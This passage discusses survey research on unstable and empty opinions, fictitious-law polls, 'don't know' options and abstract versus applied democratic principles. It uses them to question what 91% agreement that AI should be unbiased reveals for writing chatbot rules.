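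People without attitudes do not seem to have chosen evenly among the four answers, either. According to Pierce and Rose, 1,038 people took a side in 1960, of whom at most 275 had attitudes under the model. If the other 763 had split evenly among the answers, each answer would have received at least 18% of the total, but only 9% of people disagreed weakly. More than half agreed strongly, while an even split could have produced at most 45%, and only if all 275 people with attitudes had agreed strongly too. The black-and-white model could still be correct, because it requires only that the answers of people without attitudes be unrelated from one interview to the next, which is possible even if they favor some answers over others.

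For AI principles, how strongly people without a view lean towards one answer matters more than how randomly they answer. By the earlier algebra for the 91% vote, people tossing a fair coin can have made up at most 18% of those voters. Anyone who thinks that more of the 91% had no view has to explain why such people would lean so heavily towards "agree".

### Why 95% agreement needs another test

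If we copied the panel and asked people twice whether AI should be unbiased, we would learn almost nothing about whether they have stable views, because nearly everyone agrees with the statement. Suppose that nobody has a view, and that everyone agrees with probability 0.95 each time, regardless of their earlier answer. The chance of agreeing twice is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and the chance of disagreeing twice is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. So 90.5% of people would repeat their answer, which could be mistaken for evidence that nine in ten Americans hold stable views on AI bias.

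The usual remedy is to subtract the repetition that chance would produce. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed repetition − chance repetition) / (1 − chance repetition)

Kappa equals 0 when people repeat their answers no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when everyone repeats their answer. In the black-and-white model with an evenly split public, kappa equals *s*. The next table shows how kappa changes for a given level of repetition as a statement becomes more popular.

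| Agreement in each interview | Repetition by chance | Kappa if 95% repeat their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.47 |

Grouping the answers differently also changes the correction. In one table from the panel, Pierce and Rose found that the number of stable answers was 141% of what chance would produce when they kept all five categories, but 127% when they combined the five into two. They objected that combining categories made more people appear to have no attitude.

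Re-interviewing people could, in principle, supply the number missing from that algebra, the probability *a* that someone without a view agrees. The algebra assumed that everyone with a view agrees, which would mean that only people without a view ever disagree. If the organisers had re-interviewed the people who disagreed, the share who now agreed would have estimated *a*.

Only 11 people disagreed. If six of them had switched, the estimated share of voters who held a view would be 80%, and if ten had switched, it would be about 1%. To find 100 people who disagreed, the organisers would have needed more than 1,500 votes on that statement, about nine times as many as it received.

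A bigger sample would not remove two sources of error. Some of those who disagree may firmly oppose the principle, perhaps because they want a chatbot to take sides against racism. They would disagree again, which would make *a* look too low and the share with a view look too high. People with a firm view may also press the wrong button, which would make that share look too low. If every voter strongly wanted an unbiased chatbot but 5% pressed the wrong button each time, agreement would be 95%, repetition would be 90.5% and kappa would be 0. A public with no views and a 95% habit of agreeing would produce the same figures.

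Repeated interviews alone cannot distinguish a public that wants unbiased chatbots from one that just likes agreeing, because their answers are statistically identical. Researchers also have to change the question, for instance by asking people whether they agree with the opposite statement or would give up something else to get unbiased chatbots. A public that wants them should reject the opposite statement or accept the trade-off, while one that just likes agreeing might do neither.

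### Vague questions or empty minds

Converse's critics accepted that the answers were unstable, and most also accepted that few people had really changed their minds. What they disputed was that instability meant having no attitude. Pierce and Rose pictured an attitude as a range of positions rather than a point. A person's answer on a given day is

answer = attitude + error

where the error covers mood, recent events and difficulty in fitting a feeling to the options on offer. If the errors are unrelated to the attitude, the average of many answers will reveal it.

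They gave the example of someone whose true position on public power is 5 on a ten-point scale, or "depends". This person leans slightly towards agreeing in one interview, at 6, and slightly towards disagreeing in the next, at 4. If the person also likes to sound decisive, the interviewer records strong agreement and then strong disagreement, although the underlying attitude has not changed. Some questions may also combine two attitudes. A conservative who favoured integrated schools but disliked federal intervention had no good answer to a question about whether the federal government should promote integration.

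Even party identification looked unstable when every change of answer was counted. Between 1956 and 1958, 39% of people changed their answer on a five-point scale running from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Only 20% moved between the broad categories of Democrat, independent and Republican, and once Pierce and Rose set independents aside, only 5% switched parties. Few people would conclude that the 39% who changed their answer had no attitude to the parties.

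Converse was not persuaded. He complained that one of their tables would lead readers to think that answers to the power question in two interviews were almost perfectly related, with a squared correlation of 99%, when the true figure was about 10%. Smith made the more basic objection that if researchers assume a stable attitude lies beneath every answer, they can treat any amount of variation as error, and nothing in the data could show that the attitude was missing.

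Achen (1975) blamed the questions more directly. He estimated how much of the variation came from vague wording and vague response categories, applied the estimates to Converse's panel, and found that nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. On this account, voters had views, but the questions measured them badly. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) compares this kind of error to a bathroom scale that is randomly off by 20 or 30 pounds. Someone who steps on it twice may get very different readings even though their weight hasn't changed.

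Vague questions and a lack of real views would both produce unstable answers. Achen tried to tell them apart by comparing people who follow politics closely with people who don't. Vague questions should cause instability in both groups, whereas a lack of real views should cause it mainly among people who pay little attention. Achen found almost no difference between the groups. Later researchers with richer data, as Zaller recounts, have usually found that political knowledge explains some of the instability but not all of it, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

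Converse had evidence that the questions could work. People who had brought up a subject such as race unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the matching policy question, approaching the stability of party identification. The same wording therefore worked well only for people who cared about the issue. Converse also argued that politicians had coherent opinions on the same simple questions. Smith considered this argument weak, because the politicians had often answered differently worded questions, and only once. But later research found that political elites' answers to identical questions were more stable than the public's.

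People can also attach great importance to something they know little about. Smith cites a Gallup poll from the late 1970s in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget. A quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time, and another 8% wrongly thought it was. Of those who considered balance very important, 65% knew that the budget was in deficit, compared with 85% of those who considered it unimportant. A rating of "very important" is therefore a poor guide to how much thought a respondent has given the issue. This doesn't show that the first group had no attitude, since one can sincerely want a balanced budget without following the accounts.

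If Achen's explanation holds for AI principles, the people who agreed that a chatbot should be unbiased may have real attitudes that the sentence failed to capture. That should reassure a pollster, who can ask several clearer questions and combine the answers, more than someone writing a training rule, for whom the vague sentence becomes the instruction. A respondent's uncertainty about whether "unbiased" refers to stereotypes or to party politics is measurement error in a survey, but a grader applying the rule has to choose a meaning, which may not be the one the respondent would have chosen.

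### People with reasons on both sides

In a footnote, Converse considered another explanation for answers that looked random. Some people might care about an issue but feel so torn that they chose each side half the time. He thought it absurd that a question could leave one group completely certain and everyone else perfectly torn, with nobody in between. Nearly three decades later, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) built their theory around conflict but didn't require it to be evenly balanced.

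The theory expands on Zaller's idea that people average over whatever *considerations* are on their minds when they answer. A consideration is a reason for favouring one side of an issue, and most people have reasons on both sides. Which ones come to mind depends on what they have thought about recently and on chance, so most people do not have a fixed attitude to report.

One of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government spending in May 1987 because schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and never mentioned schools. Under the black-and-white model, the teacher was answering at random. Under Achen's account, the teacher had a single true position that the question measured badly. Zaller and Feldman's reading is more natural, that the teacher believed both things and a different one came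 to mind each time.

Their evidence came from a study that interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. It asked about job guarantees, aid to Black Americans, and government services. Some people explained their answer immediately after giving it. Others said what the main ideas in the question brought to mind before they answered. Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% of the first group showed some sign of ambivalence, compared with about 75% of the second. The first group mostly gave reasons for the side they had taken, while the second also gave reasons against it.

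Interviewers had to write down the remarks by hand, and coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the cases that two of them had checked. The reasons people gave correlated with their answers, averaging about 0.4 when they gave the reasons first and 0.7 when they answered first. The second figure may be higher partly because people can make up reasons to justify an answer they have already given. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that the correlations do not prove that the reasons caused the answers.

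The theory also explains why an earlier question can change a later answer, which purely random answers can't explain. In a Cold War experiment they describe, 37% of Americans would allow communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, because the earlier question had made them think about fairness.

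Zaller and Feldman also looked at a 1980 panel whose members were asked in January and June whether America should try hard to get along with Russia. Half gave the same answer both times, counting "unsure" as an answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. That gives a kappa of (0.50 − 0.30)/0.70, or 0.29. Relations with Russia were in the news almost daily, yet by this measure answers were hardly more stable than those on the ownership of power stations had been in the 1950s, though the two figures are not strictly comparable.

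The statement "AI should be unbiased" brings to mind unfair hiring software or slanted news, and hardly any reasons to disagree. On this theory, people might therefore sincerely agree every time they are asked and still be deeply ambivalent about what an unbiased chatbot would do, a combination that neither Converse nor Achen would lead one to expect. The conflict would appear only when a question brought the drawbacks to mind, for example by asking whether a chatbot should give both parties' arguments equal space when one party has its facts wrong. Stable agreement would show that the statement reliably brings the same favorable considerations to mind, and a rule based on it would fail as soon as a user raised the drawbacks.

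### What averaging can recover

The best evidence that people have real policy views comes from combining questions. In 2008 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on a broad subject such as economic policy. Averaging helps because the errors in different answers tend to cancel out. If the errors are independent, averaging four questions cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. The resulting scores were far more stable than answers to single questions. Zaller, whose work they challenged, accepts this finding.

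It doesn't show what the errors are, because averaging reduces randomness from any source, including the teacher's changing priorities and a badly worded question. A stable score on economic policy is also compatible with unstable views on each particular policy, just as a restaurant's takings can be steady even though no individual customer is predictable. The score may be enough for a party choosing its general direction, but a chatbot rule corresponds to a single question.

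Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, found a better way to separate bad questions from unstable opinions. Earlier researchers had mostly compared people by their general knowledge of politics. Freeder and colleagues compared them by whether they knew which party or candidate stood further to the left on the particular issue, and counted people as knowing this only if they answered correctly in both interviews. Using an American panel from 1972 to 1976, they averaged answers to four economic questions into one score, which should have reduced measurement error equally for everyone. Scores in the two interviews correlated at 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, and at 0.36 among people who got none right.

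Only 8% of that panel placed the candidates correctly every time, so the 0.88 is based on few people. But the pattern held across six such scales from American and British panels, with average correlations of 0.82 for people who got every placement right and 0.34 for those who got none right. General political knowledge made less difference. The pattern also held within individuals, who had steadier views on the issues where they knew the parties' positions. Any differences in how carefully people answer surveys can't explain why the same person would have steadier views on one issue, such as taxes, than on another, such as defence.

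People who knew the parties' positions had more stable views mainly when they also agreed with their own party. Freeder and colleagues do not claim to know whether the knowledge or the views come first. Some people care about an issue and learn where the parties stand, while others learn their party's position and repeat it. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. That share is higher than Converse's estimate for power and housing, but much closer to it than to Achen's conclusion that the instability came almost entirely from the questions.

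Other researchers have used statistical models that group people by their pattern of answers over several interviews, a more flexible version of what Converse did by hand. According to Freeder and colleagues, work of this kind by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi in 2001, on panels with four interviews, also fits Converse and Zaller better than a pure measurement-error account. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, applied such a model to 544 questions from ten panels. He found some people with stable answers on every issue, and a great deal of short-term wavering. Over the long run, however, people's answers were stable on average, which suggests that many people waver around a position they eventually return to.

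This research mostly concerns familiar political questions that parties had argued about for years. People have less to draw on when judging a principle such as "AI should be unbiased", since no party campaigns for biased AI and there is no opposing position to learn. However, Freeder and colleagues found that people who couldn't place the parties still had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing to desegregate schools. Most people can judge such issues without expert knowledge or already have feelings about the groups involved. If AI opinion works the same way, views on whether a hiring system may treat Black applicants worse should be steadier than views on whether a chatbot should be objective, even if both principles get 91% agreement in a single survey.

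## Opinions about laws that do not exist

Converse inferred from unstable answers that many people held no view on electric power and housing, but his critics could blame the instability on the question. Other researchers avoided this dispute by asking about laws they had made up. Nobody can have a prior view on an invented law, so people who support or oppose it must have formed their opinion during the interview, unless they mistook the law for a real one.

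In 1951 Stanley Payne wrote that 70% of the public had given an opinion on a fictional "metallic metals act". Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later found the story to be apocryphal, according to Sturgis and Smith (2010) in *Fictitious issues revisited*. When researchers ran proper experiments, the share who gave an opinion was closer to a third.

### The Public Affairs Act and its successors

In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that had never existed. Smith reports that 33% took a side. Interviewers accepted "don't know" as an answer but did not offer it. Schuman and Presser, also writing in 1980, asked a national sample about two real bills that hardly anyone had heard of, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act. Between 26% and 31% gave an opinion, though a few of them might have known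 about the bills because the bills were real.

Both teams also tried making it easy to decline. Smith's *Educated Don't Knows* gives the wording of the trade bill question, which asked whether people favoured or opposed the bill "or do you not have an opinion on that issue". Adding this option, which survey researchers call a filter, cut the share giving an opinion from about a third to about one in ten. Bishop's team used the phrase "haven't thought much about this issue", which cut the share with an opinion from 24% to 4% in one experiment described in HuffPost's *Beware*. Evidently, most people who would have improvised an opinion were happy not to when they had a respectable alternative.

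In August 2006 Sturgis and a different Smith asked people in Britain about two bills that Parliament was supposedly considering, using the names from Schuman and Presser's study. Ipsos MORI interviewers aimed to see ten people in each of 210 constituencies and asked each person about one of the bills, showing a card with five answers from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Only 15% took a side on the Monetary Control Bill and 11% on the Agricultural Trade Bill. But between a fifth and a quarter chose "neither support nor oppose", which Sturgis and Smith suspect let people be unsure without admitting ignorance. The interviewers then told people who had said "don't know" that the bill was fictitious, but didn't tell those who had given an opinion, to spare them embarrassment.

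YouGov has repeated Bishop's question online in the United States and Britain, and some people gave an opinion even with no interviewer to impress. In 2013, 15% of 334 Americans gave an opinion on repealing the Public Affairs Act, although "unsure" was an option. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports 18% in Britain, where men were twice as likely as women to give an opinion.

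### Guessing what the law would do

Schuman and Presser found that people's opinions of an obscure law were correlated with their confidence in the government, which would not happen if they had picked their answers at random, as in Converse's model. Respondents' spontaneous remarks also showed that they thought they were discussing a real issue. They had guessed from the name what the act might do, and judged it on that basis.

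In Smith's reconstruction, many people supported the Monetary Control Act because they favoured programmes to curb inflation and took the act to be one. Their reasoning was valid, but they were mistaken about the act, which concerned bank regulation.

The British answers fit this account too. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the Agricultural Trade Bill, perhaps because they thought it was about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were in the news that summer. This explanation is speculative because nobody asked respondents what they thought the bill was. HuffPost and YouGov did ask their American respondents, giving them a list of possible answers. Most (64%) were unsure, but 11% thought the Public Affairs Act was meant to reduce lavish fundraisers by elected officials, and 3% thought it banned members of Congress from having extramarital affairs.

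People guess more readily when they know who is on which side. HuffPost and YouGov told one group that President Obama wanted the Public Affairs Act repealed, and 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3% of Democrats. They told another group that Republicans in Congress wanted it repealed, and 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. Each group had more than 600 people. When the question didn't say who wanted the repeal, Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

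An opinion about a fictitious law can express a real attitude to something else, which complicates the idea of a nonattitude. A Republican who rejects whatever Obama proposes has a real attitude to Obama, but not to the Public Affairs Act. Smith makes a similar point about the minimum wage. A staunch conservative could oppose raising it without knowing what it was, because he had heard only that it was a "socialist" programme. It might then be fair to say that he had an attitude to government but none to the minimum wage.

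Guessing what a law does from its name also weakens the test of asking the same people again. Someone who always takes "monetary control" to mean lower inflation will support the act in every interview. Smith expects such answers to show some consistency over time, so a high kappa could reflect a stable guess about a law the person has never heard of. But the guess may change with the setting. In America, a majority of those with an opinion favoured the trade bill and opinion on monetary control was evenly split, while in Britain 25 years later the pattern was reversed.

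### From an unknown bill to an undefined word

Someone who reads "AI should be unbiased" can go through the same steps. She thinks of a hiring program that rejected women, takes the statement to oppose such programs, and agrees. Her neighbour thinks of a chatbot that praised one presidential candidate but refused to praise the other, and he also agrees. Both had sincere attitudes before anyone mentioned AI, hers about sex discrimination and his about political favouritism.

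A guess about the Monetary Control Act could be wrong because the Act had a text, whereas a principle for a chatbot has none when people vote on it. Developers and a grader model determine what the principle means in practice later, when the developers word the rule and the model applies it. Two neighbours can therefore interpret the principle differently without either misreading it, though either could be dismayed by the result. This account is more favourable to the public than the view that people answer at random, because it means that the votes contain information about what people value.

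The invented laws also give some evidence about *a*, the probability that someone without a view agrees, which is the unknown in the algebra for the 91% vote. Between half and two thirds of the people who took a side on an invented law favoured it. The last column below shows the share of chatbot voters who would have held a view if the rest had agreed at the same rate.

| Invented law | Gave an opinion | Share of these in favour | Implied share of chatbot voters with a view |
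|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the Public Affairs Act, America | 15% | 60% | 78% |
| Repeal of the Public Affairs Act, Britain | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Monetary Control Bill, Britain | 15% | about 67% | 73% |
| Agricultural Trade Bill, Britain | 11% | about 50% | 82% |

These shares are probably too high, because "Agricultural Trade Bill" is a dull name and "unbiased" is a word of praise. A closer test would use an invented law with an appealing name, such as a "Chatbot Fairness Act", or replace "unbiased" in the original sentence with a meaningless word. If 60% of people agreed that "AI should be orthotonic", that would be a fair estimate of how much agreement the form of the sentence produces without the word "unbiased".

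### The case against offering "don't know"

Most survey organisations don't use filters, even though filters remove so many empty answers. One reason is that filters can greatly reduce the number of answers pollsters get from interviews they have paid for. Schuman and Presser found that offering "don't know" on real issues typically raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points.

There is also a scientific reason not to offer a "don't know" option. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analysed face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990 and concluded that the option encourages satisficing. People who have views, or could form them with a little thought, choose "don't know" to save effort. The researcher then gets fewer answers, and their quality is no better.

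Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight policies, on subjects such as abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax. A random half saw a "don't know" option, and everyone was free to skip questions. People without the option skipped 10 times out of 19,240. People with it declined to take a side 15% of the time, and 38.5% of them answered "don't know" about the estate tax. One participant, who was asked about the estate tax twice but had the option only the first time, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

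Average support for the policies was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it. Most of that drop comes from counting the undecided in the total. Among people who took a side, the balance of opinion moved by only about one point on average, which was not statistically significant. This favours Krosnick's explanation that people who choose the option have ordinary views and are saving effort, since their views should then resemble those of people who take a side. If they had been answering at random, removing them should have moved the balance away from 50–50.

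The balance did move that way among the people who knew least about politics, though not on every issue. Their support shifted by 10 points on the estate tax, 7 on abortion and 6 on an infrastructure bill, while the best-informed people's answers barely changed. Krosnick therefore seems to be right about well-informed people and prominent issues, but not about poorly informed people on some other questions. Asking people how sure they felt would have missed much of the problem, since 79% of those who answered the estate tax question said they were fairly or extremely sure.

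The balance of opinion on a statement like "AI should be unbiased" is a poor test of whether people hold a view, because those without one probably lean heavily towards "agree". If they agree nine times in ten, removing all of them would leave a 91% agreement figure almost unchanged. The number of people who choose "don't know" would be much more informative than the percentage of the rest who agree.

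"Don't know" does not always mean that a person has no view. In the election surveys that Converse used, people could answer "no opinion" or, separately, "not sure, it depends". Smith calculates that "it depends" made up 34% of the answers that took no side in 1956 and 41% in 1960. Others may say "don't know" because they are shy, want privacy or want to finish the interview. Adam Berinsky found in 2004 that a "don't know" option also lets people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on subjects such as racial integration.

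### Four passes out of 169

The "Pass / Unsure" button in the chatbot consultation covered skipping, "don't know" and "it depends". Someone who thought a chatbot should be neutral about elections but not about racism might well have pressed it, and so might someone who did not understand the statement.

Only four of the 169 voters passed on chatbot bias, which at first seems reassuring when compared with polling on invented laws. When YouGov asked Americans about the fictitious Public Affairs Act and offered an "unsure" option, 85% took it. If people without a view on chatbot bias had passed at the same rate, four passes would imply that only about five of the 169 voters lacked one.

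But that calculation assumes that people notice when they have no view. They can easily tell that they haven't heard of a "Public Affairs Act", whereas everybody knows the word "unbiased". The pass rate of 2% was below the lowest share of "don't know" answers, about 6%, on the eight issues in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment. Americans in 2023 are unlikely to have had clearer views on the neutrality of chatbots than on abortion or the minimum wage. More likely, the statement was so easy to agree with that people didn't ask themselves whether they had a view. The comparison is rough, because Elkjær and Wlezien asked about policies that divide people and did not screen for interest.

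The screen is a bigger concern than the button because it relied on self-reported interest in generative AI. Sturgis and Smith found that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on invented bills. For the trade bill, the odds of giving an opinion rose by about 150% with each step up the interest scale, and the effect was stronger when interviewers asked about interest first. People who had just claimed to follow politics may have felt that they ought to have an opinion. Political knowledge had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. People who did better on a three-question political quiz were less likely to give an opinion on the trade bill. The result for the monetary bill was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

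A person's schooling seems to matter less than either. Americans without a high school education normally say "don't know" two to three times as often as college graduates. But they were more likely than graduates to give an opinion on the invented and obscure laws, perhaps because they felt more pressure to hide what they took to be ignorance. Smith shows that the difference nearly disappeared when the question had a filter, and Sturgis and Smith found no effect of education in Britain.

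The organisers' screen for chatbot use may therefore have let in both more people who knew something about AI and more people who like to have opinions. A short quiz would have told them apart better, as would including a made-up chatbot in a list of real ones, like the invented politician in Ipsos's polls. Anyone who claimed to have used the made-up chatbot would have shown how freely they answer questions about AI before they voted on any principles.

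## Near-unanimous support for democracy in two American cities, 1960

Unlike invented laws, democracy and majority rule are ideas people have heard praised since they were at school. Almost everyone agrees with statements in favour of them, so they are the closest precedent for AI principles with near-unanimous support.

Political theorists of the 1950s commonly held that a democracy needs nearly all its citizens to agree on the basic rules for winning power. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested this claim in two university towns, Ann arbor in Michigan and Tallahassee in Florida. They interviewed a random 1% of the registered voters in each town, drawn from the official lists. They doubted the claim and meant to favour it by choosing towns with unusually many educated residents and by sampling registered voters rather than residents in general.

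The interviewers asked whether people agreed with five general statements. One was that democracy is the best form of government. Two, on majority rule, were that "Public officials should be chosen by majority vote" and that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. The other two, on minority rights, were that people in the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions and to try to win majority support for their opinions. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of respondents agreed with each statement, and agreement hardly varied with town, education, income, age, sex or party.

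### Ten applications of the principles

Prothro and Grigg also wrote ten specific statements. For each, they called the answer they thought followed from the general statements the democratic answer, without claiming that it was always the best policy. The table shows the range in which the share of respondents giving that answer fell.

| Specific statement | Democratic answer | Ann Arbor | Tallahassee |
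|---|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | 50–75% | 25–50% |
| Only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects | Disagree | 10–25% | 10–25% |
| White people should not let a legally elected Black mayor take office | Disagree | 75–90% | 50–75% |
| People should not let a legally elected Communist mayor take office | Disagree | 25–50% | 25–50% |
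| The American Medical Association may try to increase doctors' influence by getting them to vote as a bloc | Agree | 25–50% | 25–50% |
| A person may make a speech against churches and religion | Agree | 50–75% | 50–75% |
| A person may make a speech for government ownership of railroads and big industries | Agree | 75–90% | 75–90% |
| An admitted Communist may make a speech for Communism | Agree | 50–75% | 25–50% |
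| A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | 75–90% | 58% |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | 25–50% | 25–50% |

No specific statement produced nearly as much agreement as the general ones. At least 75% of voters wanted to bar people who paid no tax from voting in some referendums, although at least 94.7% had agreed that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. At least about 70% of voters (94.7 + 75 − 100) therefore endorsed the principle but rejected what Prothro and Grigg saw as its plain consequence.

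Agreement this high is also nearly useless for predicting what a particular person will say about a specific case. Suppose 96 of 100 voters endorse the minority's freedom to criticise, and 50 of the 100 would let a Communist speak. Even if all four dissenters would silence him, only 50 of the 96 endorsers, or 52%, would let him speak. Learning that someone endorsed the principle would therefore raise the estimated chance that they would let him speak from 50% to only 52%.

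On all ten specific statements, the largest gap was between people with more and less schooling, a division that did not appear in answers to the general statements. But the highly educated did not reach consensus either. Among them, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee wanted the taxpayers-only vote.

Acquiescence may account for some of the drop. "Agree" was the democratic answer to all five general statements, but "disagree" was the democratic answer to six of the ten specific ones, so a habit of agreeing would raise the general figures and lower those six. It can't account for the whole drop, because fewer than 90% of respondents gave the democratic answer to each of the other four specific statements, and there was no majority for the democratic answer to the one about doctors in either town.

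The answers to specific questions were more informative than the answers to general ones, but they were still not a sure guide to behaviour. In Tallahassee, 42% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned actively for that office, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg suggest that many people with undemocratic opinions are too apathetic to act on them.

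### Party activists and everyone else

Two university towns are a narrow sample, but a larger study found the same pattern. *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (McClosky, 1964) compared politically active people with the general public, using 1950s surveys of several thousand people. According to the lecture slides *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, both groups overwhelmingly supported abstract principles but gave much less support to specific applications. The activists broadly accepted the "rules of the game", while the public did not reach the 75% agreement that McClosky required for consensus. The activists were also more consistent.

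Whether the two cities showed consensus depends on the threshold. Prothro and Grigg counted anything significantly below 98% agreement as less than consensus. By McClosky's lower standard, both cities had a consensus in favour of letting people argue for nationalised railroads and in favour of denying some citizens a vote.

McClosky concluded that the "articulate classes", especially the politically active, were the real carriers of the democratic creed. But *Use My Words against Me*, a recent study, found that many state and local politicians were no more committed to democratic principles than the public. McClosky's result may therefore reflect his period or the questions he asked.

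### The same statements in 2017

UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion's *Citizen Attitudes about Democratic Values and American Democracy* (2017) reports an online survey of 1,000 American adults. Two of the survey's six general statements kept the exact 1960 wording, but people could now answer "neither agree nor disagree".

| General statement, 2017 | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
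| People in the minority should be free to try to win majority support (as in 1960) | 62% | 29% | 10% |
| Public officials should be chosen by majority vote (as in 1960) | 75% | 16% | 10% |
| The media should be able to report without government censorship | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| Free speech for all, whatever their views | 78% | 13% | 8% |
| People should be allowed to express unpopular opinions without fear of punishment | 82% | 12% | 6% |
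| Everyone is entitled to the same legal protections, whatever their political views | 84% | 11% | 5% |

In its summary, the UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion calls the middle group "uncertain" and reports 89% agreement on legal protections. The full results put agreement at 84%, with 21% agreeing somewhat and 63% strongly. People who choose the middle answer, like those who answer "don't know", may not be uncertain.

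On the freedom to win majority support, agreement was at least 32 points lower than in 1960. Much of that gap disappears among people who took a side, 86% of whom agreed. Among people with postgraduate education, who most resemble the residents of a university town, 87% agreed and about 2% disagreed, so 98% of those who took a side agreed. Among people with no more than a high school education, 37% chose the middle answer. The 1960 figures may have included many people like them who agreed because they had no middle option.

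That is only a guess, because much else had changed. The 2017 survey covered adults nationwide rather than registered voters in two towns, and no interviewer was present. Attitudes to the groups in the specific statements had also changed. *Trends in Support for Civil Liberties* (Smith, 2011) reports that Americans had become substantially more willing to let Communists and opponents of religion speak in their communities. But when Gallup asked more recently whether people with radical views should be prevented from running for office, 33% agreed, 38% disagreed and 27% were neutral.

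General statements also lose support when they mention a principle's possible downsides. In an early poll reported by Time, 32% of Americans said that people should not be allowed to say "anything they want to" in a public speech, even in peacetime. A survey by the Cato Institute (2017) found that 59% would allow people to express unpopular opinions in public, even ones deeply offensive to others, 23 points below the 82% who supported allowing unpopular opinions in the UMass Lowell survey earlier that summer. The questions differed in other ways, but the mention of offence is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

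### Empty agreement or competing values

One explanation for the 1960 results is that people agreed with the general principles only because they recognised phrases they had learned to approve of. On this account, when a question mentioned Communists, they answered from their feelings about Communists rather than from the principle.

The rival explanation is that people held the principles and weighed them against other things they cared about, such as national security. Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944) had already described people as holding general and specific values at once, while regarding the general ones as morally higher. McClosky noted that nobody can enforce one democratic value absolutely without infringing others. For instance, majority rule and minority rights conflict whenever a majority votes to silence its critics.

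Prothro and Grigg leaned towards this explanation. They inferred that people who would silence a Communist opposed Communism rather than free speech, especially since the same people endorsed free speech in general. But they assumed that the general endorsement was sincere, which is the point in dispute.

Some of the specific statements may also not follow from the general ones. Prothro and Grigg reasoned that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and that people who pay no tax are citizens, so they should have a vote on tax-supported projects. This argument is hard to fault, although cities often restricted such votes, and some respondents may have approved of the restriction because it was familiar. The statement about doctors follows much less clearly, because someone who wants every citizen to have an equal chance of influence could reasonably object to a professional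 body that tries to increase its own members' influence. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, argued that both this questionnaire and McClosky's were carelessly constructed and assumed a narrow idea of democracy.

To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to measure how much people dislike a group and whether they would still protect its rights. If people don't hold the principle, only their dislike should affect their answers. If they do, some should protect groups they detest, and support should fall gradually as the principle demands more sacrifice. Trade-off experiments can test for this pattern with AI principles. Researchers could also point out the contradiction to people. Those who hold the principle should change their answer or defend an exception, while those who don't may see nothing to explain.

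The 2017 survey came close to the first of these tests by applying principles to specific cases and randomly varying which political side would benefit. The next table compares support for the principle when it favoured people's own side with support when it favoured their opponents.

| Principle and respondents | Favours own side | Favours other side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial speakers on campus, Democrats | 59% | 44% | 15 |
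| Controversial speakers on campus, Republicans | 72% | 56% | 16 |
| Right to rally again after derogatory chants, Democrats | 83% | 66% | 17 |
| Right to rally again after derogatory chants, Republicans | 65% | 49% | 16 |
| Journalists may protect sources, Democrats | 87% | 70% | 17 |
| Journalists may protect sources, Republicans | 81% | 48% | 33 |
| Presidents should not criticise judges, Democrats | 88% | 26% | 62 |
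| Presidents should not criticise judges, Republicans | 70% | 53% | 17 |

The speakers were the conservative Ann Coulter and the liberal Michael Moore, and the rallies were by Black Lives Matter and the alt-right, a far-right movement that many Republicans would not consider their own side. Each gap is a lower bound on the share of people whose answer depended on who benefited. Each group probably included only 100 to 150 people from each party, so the smaller gaps are imprecise. The 62-point gap could have another cause, because the question quoted Donald Trump attacking a "so-called judge" but Barack Obama disputing a ruling. A Democrat could consistently object to attacking a judge and accept disputing a ruling.

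Partisanship can reverse the same person's answer. Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy* followed the same respondents over several years and found that 65% of Republicans supported congressional oversight of the president under Trump in 2019, compared with 92% under Joe Biden in 2022. But partisanship isn't all that matters, because many Democrats would have protected the other side. Among Democrats, 66% would have let the alt-right rally again, and 44% would have let Coulter speak, only 5 points fewer than when the question named nobody.

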